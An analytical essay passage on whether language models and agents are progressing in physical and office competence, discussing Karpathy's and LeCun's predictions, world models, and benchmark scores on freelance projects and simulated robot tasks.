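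Karpathy was too cautious about how soon AI agents would become useful. In October 2025 he expected it to take about a decade to fix the weaknesses that kept them from working like employees, including their lack of continual learning. By June 2026, as Willison records, he wrote of Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". Agents have become far more useful without the continual learning that he and Sutton thought was missing.

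### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models lack a cat's grasp of the physical world and that adding more text won't supply it. Investors funded his company, AMI Labs, in March 2026 to build world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of picking up a cup before touching it.

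LeCun helped develop V-JEPA at Meta, so its results are some evidence about his approach. It learned something like object permanence from video. But its successor scored only slightly above chance on the harder test, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* classes Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, the better of the two fast controllers in Nvidia's robot tests, as a "world action model", and π0.5 as a VLA. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy scored 36.8% and π0.5 scored 28.0%. This could support LeCun's case for world models, but the advantage may come from size, since Cosmos3-Nano-Policy has 16 billion parameters and a version with 4 billion scored 22.9%, below π0.5. Astra scored 57.1% in the same tests. LeCun could fairly reply that he wants to build a different kind of controller, because he favours networks that predict an abstract description of what comes next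 over those that generate the video itself.

Nobody seems to have given a cat and a 2026 language model the same physical task, so his comparison hasn't been tested literally. It is plausible for leaping onto a shelf or catching a moving object, but less so for finding a named object in an unfamiliar house, which Astra usually managed in simulation.

LeCun's claim could mean that language models cannot reach human-level cognition, or that they cannot act competently in the physical world. The first reading now looks doubtful, at least for desk work, because models produced the proofs and completed more freelance projects despite their lack of physical understanding. The second has more support, but the gap in physical competence is closing faster than one would expect if text were useless for developing it.

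### Where a language model belongs on the animal scale

Language models don't fit on Moravec's scale, which runs from lizards to humans and puts abstract reasoning at the top. They would rank above almost everyone at proving theorems but below a dog at fetching a ball. Averaging these ranks into a single level would be misleading, because it would hide that a model is much better suited to a mathematician's work than to a dishwasher's.

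Physical and intellectual abilities are related, though. In Anthropic's table, the four models with scores on both the Remote Labor Index and RoboDojo rank in the same order on each.

| Model | Freelance projects | Simulated robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 27.6% |

Both scores were about 2.3 times as high for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1. This suggests that some of what makes a model better at office work also makes it better at controlling a robot, which would help a project that starts with language. However, the sample is only four models, and three come from the company that ran the robot tests. That company may also have trained its newer model on similar tasks.

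Programming skill could also explain the pattern. The four models rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding tests in the table, and Si and colleagues showed how much Astra gains on RoboDojo by writing programs. Turning a small object in a robot's fingers would be a better test of whether general ability carries over to controlling a body, because a program helps less when success depends on constant small adjustments in response to touch.
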